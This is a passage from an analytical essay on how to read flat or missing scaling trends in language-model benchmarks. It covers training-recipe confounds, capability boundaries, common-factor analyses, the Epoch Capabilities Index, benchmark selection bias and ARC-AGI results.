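A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, and c_e is the compute at which scores start to rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. If the gap in the worked example were 19 points instead of 20, a true gain of 10 points would shrink to half a point.

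The researchers suspected that developers had begun to train on the test task, which means using knowledge of what benchmarks ask for to design the training. This differs from leaking the test questions into the training data. Some developers mixed instructions and answers into the pretraining text, and others chose their data by checking which mixtures raised benchmark scores.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. They also ran the multiple-choice tests in both answer formats, letters and cloze. The table shows the gap between newer and older models, in points.

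| Benchmark | Usual or lettered format | Cloze format | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 11.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | – | 0.5 |

None of the gaps in the last two columns was statistically significant. The newer models were better at answering with letters, but there was little sign that they knew more. The researchers could also create the gap by fine-tuning only some of the older models, which then scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the rest.

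Unequal preparation can hide a scaling trend completely. Before the fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored no better than chance on MMLU, so scale appeared to make no difference within that family. Afterwards, Pythia's scores rose with compute much as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 did. Across all the older models, log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before the fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples.

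This is strong evidence for the defenders, because the gap appeared and disappeared when the researchers changed the suspected cause. It also explains some cases where a small model matches a large one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, and the two had similar pretraining compute.

But the same experiment weakens the defenders' argument that forecasts based on today's training methods tend to underestimate future capabilities. After equal fine-tuning, the apparent improvement since November 2023 in the best scores per unit of compute shrank to about a sixth. So some of the apparent improvement in training methods is better preparation for the benchmark, which may not carry over to other tasks.

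A pooled trend can still appear despite a large gap between recipes if the models span a wide enough range of compute. The 56 models spanned about four orders of magnitude, and scores on both benchmarks rose with compute even before the adjustment. Over a range that wide, the mix of recipes would have to be very uneven to flatten the trend.

### How much of a score comes from scale

Models differ in more than their preparation for the test. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, by Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, catalogued the design of 92 open base models, including how much of their training text was code or web pages and the architecture of their networks. It then used the other models to predict each model's scores in three ways: from the median score, from parameters and training tokens alone, and from those two plus the design features. The average errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

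| Benchmark | Median guess | Scale only | Scale and recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| LAMBADA | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Scale alone removed about two-thirds of the error on HellaSwag and MMLU, even though the models came from many developers, but less than a third on HumanEval. The recipe features helped on every benchmark, but usually less than scale did.

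Differences in recipe do not explain every weak result. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, predictions from scale were worse than guessing the median, and adding the recipe features barely helped. The features were coarse, though, because few developers publish their training data in full. Liu and colleagues predicted scores only within the range of sizes they had, so their errors are weak evidence of how well anyone could forecast a much larger model.

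### The best models at each level of compute

A forecaster can ignore weak recipes instead of correcting for every recipe. This is the idea behind the capability boundaries in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. Weak recipes lower the average score at a given level of compute but have little effect on the highest scores.

The study drew on about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026, roughly 5,000 with existing scores and 2,000 that the researchers tested themselves. Most were fine-tuned versions of a smaller number of base models, and each version counted as having its base model's pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve:

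$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z), \qquad \beta \ge 0$$

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, y₀ and y₀ + L are the lower and upper limits of the score, and β sets how quickly the fitted curve rises. To put 98% of models at or below the fitted curve, the fitting procedure penalises a model above it about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below.

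The researchers did not use the best score because one unusual model can determine it. For example, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best version of the same base model scored 36%.

For the backtest, they split the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary to one period and checked it against the next. If the boundary holds, 98% of the newer models should score at or below it. On BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro, the science test GPQA and the reasoning test MuSR, the share was within two percentage points of that. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, too many newer models scored above the boundary, especially in the earliest comparison. IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, had the same problem to a lesser degree.

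Coverage within two points of the 98% target doesn't establish that the boundary is accurate. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so a boundary drawn far too high would also miss the target by only two points. The test therefore shows that newer models seldom score above the boundary, but not that they come close to it.

A comparison with a flat line, which ignores compute, is more informative, and it shows that knowing a model's compute clearly helped, though not enormously. In the next period, the flat line's coverage was off by 3.6 points and the S-curve's by 2.2, averaged over all six benchmarks and measured within narrow bands of compute. The S-curve did about 21% better on the error measure used for fitting, which also penalises a boundary for being too high.

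The formula also doesn't allow β to be negative, so the boundary can be flat but can never fall, and a slight rise is weak evidence of a trend. The researchers checked only levels of compute that both periods covered, so they showed that the boundary often stays the same for a few months, but not that it can predict how a model larger than any so far will perform.

Whether a trend appears can depend on the choice between base and post-trained models. Among base models from different families, those with more compute often scored lower, while the upper edge of post-trained scores rose much more consistently with compute. On MuSR, larger base models had no clear advantage over smaller ones, but size helped more clearly after post-training. Base models were already close to the upper edge of post-trained scores on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5, so their scores may be a poor guide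 to how well post-trained models will do at mathematics.

### No pattern in mathematics at the frontier

Critics could cite an appendix to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. When the researchers applied the same method to leading models, including closed ones, they saw no gain from compute on MATH Level 5 or on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition. But scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of especially hard science questions, clearly rose with compute.

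One possible explanation is that methods for teaching models mathematics improved so fast that a model's release date mattered more than its pretraining compute. That would fit the results for open models, whose mathematics boundary kept moving. Another is that the best models were too close to full marks to show further gains.

Poor compute estimates or a narrow range of compute are less convincing explanations, because either should have weakened the trend on GPQA Diamond too. This argument works only if both comparisons use mostly the same models, and the appendix does not show that they do.

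Leaked questions are another possibility. In a separate check on 90 models, the researchers tested whether models released after the 2025 AIME scored higher on it than their results on an older mathematics test would predict. These models had a small advantage that could easily be chance (p = 0.15), which is no clear sign of leakage but doesn't rule out a modest effect.

It is also possible that extra pretraining compute did nothing for mathematics at this level. The plots can't distinguish that from the effect of a change in recipes, since no developer varied compute while holding the recipe fixed. The appendix gives no slopes or ranges of uncertainty for these fits, so the lack of a visible trend doesn't establish that the true slope is zero. Either way, a forecaster should be wary of predicting a leading model's mathematics score from pretraining compute alone.

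**Small models at mathematics and at facts.** The researchers also tested Hooker's claim that compact models overtake larger ones. They estimated the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters at the earliest and latest dates in their data:

| Benchmark | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The best small models went from almost no correct answers on MATH Level 5 to nearly full marks, with no increase in size. Hooker is right about mathematics, at least on this benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, small models improved a great deal but larger ones kept their lead.

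Even in mathematics, the result doesn't mean that size stopped mattering, because a score of 0.94 leaves larger models little room to do better. Between the start and end of the period, the estimated effect of size, measured in log-odds, rose from 0.25 to 0.76 on MATH Level 5 and from 0.00 to 0.47 on MMLU-Pro.

Hooker had used an older version of the leaderboard, with different benchmarks. When the researchers fitted boundaries to that version, more compute brought little or no gain by the third of four periods on every benchmark except MMLU. They suspected that the tests were too old or that models had seen the questions. Scaling may therefore have appeared to stop on that leaderboard partly because its benchmarks no longer measured capabilities well.

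### Two old families at the floor

Comparing models within a family avoids mixing training recipes, but the conclusion then depends on whether the family is typical. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) tested two families, OPT and Pythia, in sizes from 70 million to 30 billion parameters. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, the OPT models scored between 19.2% and 20.4% across a 240-fold range of sizes, while their loss on the task fell by 31%. Their accuracy at arithmetic, however, rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín concluded that scaling these families beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters improves performance on knowledge-heavy tasks very little.

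Unlike most no-trend results, this one is precise enough to call flat. With 250 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the questions are the main source of noise, the gain per tenfold increase in size across the seven OPT models has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a gain of 5 points would have been easy to detect.

All the scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so none of the models showed measurable ability on the benchmark, and the results show no turning point at 1 or 2 billion parameters. The answer format is one plausible cause of the flat trend. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that small models strongly favour the answer "A". If a model always picks the same letter, its score is the share of questions with that letter as the answer, regardless of the model's size.

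The falling loss fits this explanation. Marín reports that it went from 3.1 to 2.1, which means the typical probability given to the right answer rose from about 5% to 12%. If this is the loss on the answer letter, a model that split its probability evenly among the four letters would do better, with a loss of 1.39. The larger models could have been learning to reply with a letter without learning any mathematics.

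The paper's MMLU scores are also inconsistent. In a separate experiment, two of the OPT models scored 44% and 50% before any changes, more than twice the level in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference, but all the MMLU figures in that experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests a very small set of questions.

The Pythia result doesn't generalise fully, because Pythia's MMLU scores rose with compute once the models had practised the format. That finding covers MMLU as a whole, so it doesn't show that scores on the mathematics questions alone would rise too. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 on model families that were already old, and leaves open whether other designs would show the same ceiling.

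*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a much broader test of factual knowledge, suggests the opposite. Its 1,400 questions cover facts that a model can't work out, such as the year an obscure institution opened. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² of 0.91) across 93 open models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Li found no sign that newer models knew more than older ones of the same size. So for this kind of knowledge, pooling models trained with different recipes did little to obscure the scaling trend.

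Li's method probably makes the trend look cleaner than it is. When selecting questions, Li dropped any that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. The study also measures parameters rather than compute, and the two don't always increase together. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and their compute depends on those active parameters. Li found that total parameters predicted such models' knowledge better than active ones did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). A plot of factual recall against compute would therefore be noisier than Li's plot against size.

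Marín's idea of a ceiling has some support from *Beyond Scaling* (Jiang, 2026), which studied 24 models and found diminishing returns from both size and data, with signs of an upper limit on how much a model can remember from pretraining alone. This is partly consistent with Li's straight line, on which each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points, so every extra billion parameters adds less than the one before. A forecaster should expect each further gain in knowledge to require a larger increase in size, but has little reason to expect gains to stop at 2 billion parameters.

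### Models whose compute nobody knows

The comparison that would settle the question is often impossible for the most capable models because their developers do not disclose how much compute they used. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both a training-compute estimate and a time horizon from METR.

The gaps follow a pattern:

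| | Closed systems (27) | Open-weight systems (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute known or estimated | 8 | 35 |
| METR time horizon available | 26 | 0 |

None of the closed systems from 2026 in the audit had a compute estimate. Costa chose the 62 systems for the analysis and does not present them as a census, so another sample would give different percentages. But the split between open and closed models is so sharp that it would probably remain.

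Costa could fit a line through the seven systems but does not treat it as a scaling law, since algorithms, data and testing methods also differed. Seven systems are too few to separate the effect of compute from these differences, so neither critics nor defenders of compute-based forecasts can rely on whether today's best agents show a trend.

The missing data could also hide a real scaling trend in benchmark comparisons. A researcher who keeps only models with known compute will lose most of the newest closed models, which probably combine high compute with a recent recipe. The remaining models are older large ones and newer open ones, many of them small. The worked example had roughly this mix, where the share of models using the newer recipe fell as compute rose and the slope vanished.

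Outsiders can close part of the gap by measuring the time horizons of open models, as Whitfill and colleagues did for Llama, but they can only estimate the training compute of closed models.

### What the defence costs

If differences in recipe explain a missing trend, then compute alone predicts less. In the worked example, a forecaster who knew that a model would be trained with exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, and who extended the older recipe's line to that point, would predict a score of 70, but a model trained with the newer recipe would score 90.

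Prices show how quickly the resources needed to reach a given score can change. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), put the annual fall at five- to tenfold.

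These are the costs of running a model, so they can't be used to estimate the compute needed to train one. Cheaper chips and competition between companies lower these costs without changing how much training a given score requires. Epoch AI also warns that developers may have trained models specifically for these tests, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the research.

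The retrospective on Cotra's forecast gives a better figure for training, with algorithms improving by about 200% a year. At that rate, the same training compute becomes three times as effective each year and about 80 times as effective after four years. The recipes in a sample of models from 2022 to 2026 could therefore differ by almost as much as the hundredfold gap in the example.

A forecaster can respond by also predicting improvements in recipes and adding them to the growth in compute, but the forecast then depends on a second trend, as Cotra's did. Capability boundaries avoid this problem for a few months at a time, although in mathematics they went out of date even within that period.

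The defence also applies to results that defenders like, so a steep trend across pooled models needs the same scrutiny as a flat one. If scores stay flat among models trained with the same recipe but widely different amounts of compute, defenders need another explanation.

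## Whether one task family speaks for capabilities in general

Suppose a no-trend result passes every check so far: the models shared a recipe and differed widely in compute, the scoring was fair, and the slope was estimated precisely enough to call flat. The result still covers only one family of tasks, while many forecasts cover far more. Its implications for other tasks depend on how closely scores on different tasks correlate.

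If scores on different tasks usually move together, a flat result on one may mean that general ability has stopped rising with compute, or that this task depends on something the others don't. Testing the same models on other benchmarks helps to separate these explanations. If their scores rise there, the flat task is an exception. Without such tests, a flat result on a task that normally follows the others is a serious reason to suspect that scores on the others have stopped rising too.

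### How researchers extract common factors

The usual starting point is *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), in which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis to the scores. The first component is the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier components.

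The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The table shows the weights for five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
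| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.27 |

All eight weights on the first component are positive, so a model with a high value on it is good at most things. The second component mainly contrasts mathematics and programming with common sense, and the third mostly reflects programming.

Ruan and colleagues next compared the components with training compute. Within a family, they modelled each component S as a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

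$$S = \theta_f \log_{10} C + \nu_f$$

Each family f has its own slope θ and starting level ν. For the first component, the line explained at least 94% of the variation in each of the twelve plotted families. Open families often have only three to five model sizes, and a line fits so few points easily, so this is weaker evidence than the same percentage would be with more sizes.

Ten times the compute raised the first component by 0.52 in Llama 2 but by only 0.17 in Pythia and 0.13 in OPT. Pythia and OPT are the two families in which Marín found flat scores on knowledge questions. They gained unusually little from extra compute on benchmarks in general, which is another reason not to extend Marín's result to newer models.

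The weights also roughly indicate how much a flat result on one benchmark matters. If compute raised only the first component, GSM8K scores would rise about seven times as much as TruthfulQA scores. Flat GSM8K scores would then be hard to reconcile with rising general ability, but flat TruthfulQA scores would be almost no evidence against it. However, a small weight can simply mean that models' scores on a benchmark are close together, as they were on TruthfulQA in Liu and colleagues' sample.

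The 97% figure does not show that trendless tasks are rare, because principal component analysis describes only how scores vary together. If every model got the same score on a ninth benchmark, that benchmark would add no variation for the components to explain, and the figure would stay at 97% as long as scores were left in their original units.

Common factors can still help predict results on tasks outside the original set. Ruan and colleagues used them to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simple benchmarks and models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also found that programming ability was especially important for agents, so a forecaster who knew only a model's general capability level would have missed useful information.

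### Only the first component clearly follows compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* repeated the analysis with post-trained models on the six benchmarks of a newer leaderboard. Three components again explained most of the variation, about 95%. The researchers then fitted a capability boundary to each component. The first boundary rose clearly with pretraining compute, while the other two were almost flat.

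Defenders of compute-based forecasts can argue that this supports using compute to forecast general capability, because the component that captures the most variation is the one that follows compute. On this reading, a flat result on one task usually reflects features of that task rather than general capability.

Compute did little to predict the other components, which reflect real differences between models, such as being better at mathematics than at following instructions. This supports the critics' point that an average can hide the one ability a job needs.

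Both readings fit the data. Later components usually contrast some benchmarks with others, as the second does in Ruan and colleagues' table, so a flat second component means that the balance between those benchmarks stayed about the same. Scores on all of them could still have risen together, so a flat component does not mean that some ability failed to improve.

The evidence that the later components are unrelated to compute is also weaker than it looks in the plots. The sign of a component is arbitrary, because reversing all its weights gives an equally good component. A fitted boundary can never fall as compute increases, so if a component shifted steadily with compute, its boundary would rise with one choice of sign and stay flat with the other.

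Ruan and colleagues, however, found that within model families the second and third components also generally changed linearly with log compute. The two findings can both be true, because developers choose how much mathematics or code to put in the training data, and those choices may outweigh the effect of compute when researchers pool models from many developers. If so, compute does influence the balance of abilities among models trained with the same recipe, but a forecaster who doesn't know the recipe can't make much use of that.

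### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the idea of a common factor into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so comparing an old model with a new one on the same test is often impossible. The index links tests through the models that took more than one of them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it rests on this formula:

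$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr)$$

C is the model's capability (not compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from the scores, without using release dates or compute, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

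A benchmark's slope matters when someone judges a trend from that benchmark alone. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a test of machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI. Both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively.

| Model's ECI | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

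The same gain of 10 index points adds 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other. It adds almost nothing when a model is far below a test's difficulty level. Under the formula, a model's expected ARC-AGI score would rise from about 0.1% to 0.5% if its index went from 110 to 120, which a tester would probably report as no trend.

These are some of Epoch AI's estimates:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
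|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 114 | 106–118 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 159–165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, a new record. Zvi reported in the AI newsletter *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then matched it. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering.

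Because methods improved over the same years, comparing different sizes within a model family is a better guide to the effect of compute. In Epoch AI's data, the six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, score 87, 102, 107, 113, 116 and 119. The smallest model's interval is wide, from 63 to 99, but the scores rise with size, as a defender of compute-based forecasts would expect.

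### What the index leaves out

A single number can summarise many abilities only if they rise and fall together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, say this assumption is false and that they adopted it for simplicity. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their statistical model's predictions explained 71% of the variation on average.

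The prediction errors followed a pattern on some tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general level implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different abilities.

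A benchmark with no trend has very little influence on the index. If scores on a task are unrelated to scores on other tasks, the best-fitting slope is close to zero, and the task barely affects any model's estimated capability. The current method also requires every slope to be positive, so it can represent a benchmark on which more capable models do worse only as a nearly flat one with a lot of noise. The index could therefore keep rising while an important ability stagnated or declined.

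Epoch AI also calculates indices for single domains, such as mathematics. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability from its scores in that domain. They can show that a model is better at mathematics than its general level would suggest, but not that models as a group are behind in mathematics, because Epoch AI puts all the domain scores on the same level as the general index.

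### Capability has no natural unit

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Psychologists have long argued over the same claim about IQ points, and the objection to it applies here too. Benchmark scores can show that one model is more capable than another, but not by how much. The spacing between index scores comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose.

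To see why, define a new scale K that doubles with every five points of ECI:

$$K = 2^{\,\text{ECI}/5}$$

Rewriting the formula for expected scores in terms of K leaves its fit to every benchmark score unchanged. But linear progress of 14 points a year on the ECI becomes sevenfold growth each year in K. K also has an empirical basis. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues likewise found that estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. So the ECI and the time horizon show much the same progress, which looks linear on the ECI and exponential on the time horizon.

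The time horizon isn't an obviously better measure of capability itself, either. If capability were proportional to it, each doubling would add as much capability as all earlier progress.

The objection also affects claims about diminishing returns. On the ECI, Llama 3.1 scores 115 with 8 billion parameters, 125 with 70 billion and 129 with 405 billion, so the gain per tenfold increase in size falls by more than half, from about 11 points to about 5. On K, with the smallest model set to 1, the scores are 1, 4.1 and 6.6, and the gain per tenfold increase stays at about 3.3. The smallest model's ECI interval, from 104 to 121, is too wide to support either conclusion about Llama, but narrower intervals would not determine which scale to use.

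Changes in the tests can also alter the measured trend. Benchmark designers shifted towards hard mathematics, coding and multi-step problems at about the time reasoning models appeared, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from testing more of what the new models were good at.

The objection leaves many claims intact. Stretching a scale does not change which of two models scores higher, so "more compute gives more capability" means the same on the stretched scale. A result showing no trend is also unaffected, because equal scores stay equal. Only claims that progress is accelerating, slowing or exponential need a unit. A forecaster can get one by predicting a quantity that already has a unit, such as the share of a company's software faults that an agent repairs or the price of each repair.

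### How tasks get chosen

Any claim about tasks in general depends on which tasks people measure, and benchmarks are not a random sample of the work AI might do.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Eleven of the 99 submissions won. Some of the winning tasks required a model to ignore a habit it had learned from its training text, for example by accepting a new definition of a familiar symbol. These tasks show that more scale can hurt performance, but not how often it does, because the contest rewarded entrants for finding exceptions. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei and colleagues tested larger models on the eleven tasks. Scores on six tasks fell and then rose again as models grew, and only four tasks still showed inverse scaling.

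A subtler bias arises when designers build a new benchmark from questions that current models get wrong. Suppose a strong model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly and a weak model 50%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The designer keeps the 300 questions that the strong model missed. The strong model scores zero on those and the weak one about 50%, so the selection alone produces a steep inverse trend. Real models tend to find the same questions hard, which shrinks the effect, but anyone who tests scaling on such a benchmark should still leave out the models used to build it.

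Testers drop benchmarks once most models do well on them. Epoch AI says it aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These criteria are sensible for comparing today's best models, but a collection of only unsaturated benchmarks leaves out the tasks on which scaling has already succeeded. The index reduces this problem by including older benchmarks too.

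The bias at the other end is harder to correct. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so every model in the index has had some success on several benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models had scored well on them. Every benchmark in the index must also be scored between 0 and 1, which excludes much open-ended work.

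Ye, Fu, Ren and Jia studied which tasks best represent the rest in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023). They trained a small neural network on BIG-bench records to predict a score from the model family, its size, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The network explained more than 95% of the variation in scores on records held out at random. That test was fairly easy, since the network had usually seen the same task and the same model in other combinations.

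They then searched for small sets of tasks that best let the network predict the scores on all the others. One set had a third as many tasks as BIG-Bench Hard, a well-known selection of difficult tasks, but was as informative about new model families. Grouping similar tasks and taking one from near the middle of each group also worked well. So a few tasks can represent a large collection if they differ from one another, but a family of similar tasks lacks that variety, however many questions it contains.

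### A gap with a known cause

Researchers can use correlations between benchmarks to judge how far a flat result extends. If they know why the score is flat, they can also ask where else the same cause applies.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) offers such an explanation for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. These models learn largely from captioned pictures, and people who write captions leave out what a viewer can see. Someone who posts a photograph of a dinner might write "birthday at last" without mentioning that six people are sitting to the left of a window and none is wearing a hat. The study found too few examples of counting, spatial relations and negation in the training data. The models reasoned poorly about all three, and larger models and more data of the same sort did not fix this. Training on annotations that people had written to supply the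 missing information did help.

More compute can fail to raise scores on a task even if scaling has no general limit, because the training data may rarely include what the task requires. A caption may mention a birthday but rarely says how many things are in the picture, so a hundred times as many captions would still contain very few counts. Similar gaps may exist wherever people rarely write down what a task requires because they take it for granted. This gives no reason to expect flat scores in programming, for example, where the training text contains the code itself.

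Whether such a gap matters to a general forecast depends first on whether the forecast's target requires the missing skill. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a model succeeds at nine of them 90% of the time and at the tenth, which involves counting objects in an image, 40% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole job 15% of the time. If scaling raises the success rate on each of the nine steps to 99% but leaves the tenth at 40%, the average success rate per step rises from 85% to 93%, but the model still completes only 37% of jobs. Further improvement on the nine steps cannot raise that figure above 40%. The gap would not affect a job that did not involve images.

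How much a gap in one skill matters to a forecast also depends on how long the gap lasts. Developers who know the cause can collect the missing data, as the annotation result suggests, and they have a strong incentive to do so if the gap is delaying a valuable product. Forecasters may have to allow for the gap when predicting next year's capabilities, but for 2035 they can reasonably assume that someone will have closed it, unless the data are very expensive to collect.

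Forecasts based on loss are the most vulnerable to gaps of this kind. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, for example, assumes that a model is as competent as an expert if its writing passes for an expert's. But experts may leave out things that all their colleagues already know, so a model could match their text closely without having learned those things.

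## Whether the right kind of compute was measured

Most of the scaling tests described so far compare models by pretraining compute. Developers also use compute in other ways, and performance on a task may barely improve with more pretraining but improve quickly when they use the compute in one of those ways. A result showing no trend therefore counts against a forecast only if both concern the same kind of compute.

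### Three ways to spend compute

Developers spend compute on reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, a model attempts problems, a checker marks the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful kinds of answer more likely. Developers use it to train models that reason at length before answering. The finished model also uses compute at inference, and testers can increase this by letting it write more tokens or make more attempts.

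The benefit of one kind of compute can depend on another. Suppose two models, one with ten times the pretraining compute of the other, get these scores on a test:

| | Answers at once | Reasons at length |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 3% | 15% |
| Larger model | 5% | 50% |

An increase in pretraining compute adds 35 points when the models reason before answering, but only two when they must answer immediately. A tester who measured only immediate answers might report no trend.

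### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, and each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are of little use. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

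Language models did far worse. In a talk summarised by getAbstract, Chollet said that a 50,000-fold increase in scale had raised scores from 0% to only about 10%. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* identifies GPT-4.5 as the model that reached about 10%. Chollet (2025) concluded in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." In his view, pretraining gives a model a large store of small programs that it can fetch and apply, but an unfamiliar puzzle requires it to build a new program on the spot.

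If the 50,000-fold figure refers to compute, it is 4.7 orders of magnitude, so scores rose by about two points per tenfold increase. On a test of 100 puzzles, a score of 10% has a standard error of three points, which would put the upper limit of the slope at about 3.4 points. Even that is too low for a forecast that requires five points per tenfold increase, unless differences in training recipe hid a steeper trend.

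Other tests of models without long reasoning suggest some improvement. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) tested models on 100 of the public training puzzles and reported scores of 5% for the smaller Llama 3 model, 9% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 19% for GPT-4o. The gap between the two Llama models is only four puzzles and could be luck. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, reported in *OpenAI o1 results* that GPT-4o scored 5% on a semi-private set and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14%, with both taking about 20 seconds per puzzle. Because one wrong square fails a whole puzzle, base models may have been getting closer to the answers before their scores rose.

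### What o3 changed

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored far higher than any of these. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results for two inference budgets on 100 semi-private puzzles:

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
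| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Dividing tokens by attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both cases, so the larger budget went to more attempts rather than longer ones. Using about 170 times as much compute added 12 points, or roughly five points per tenfold increase in compute.

That slope is far too shallow to explain the rise from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7%. Most of the rise must have come from other differences between the models, including o3's training in reasoning and the length of each attempt.

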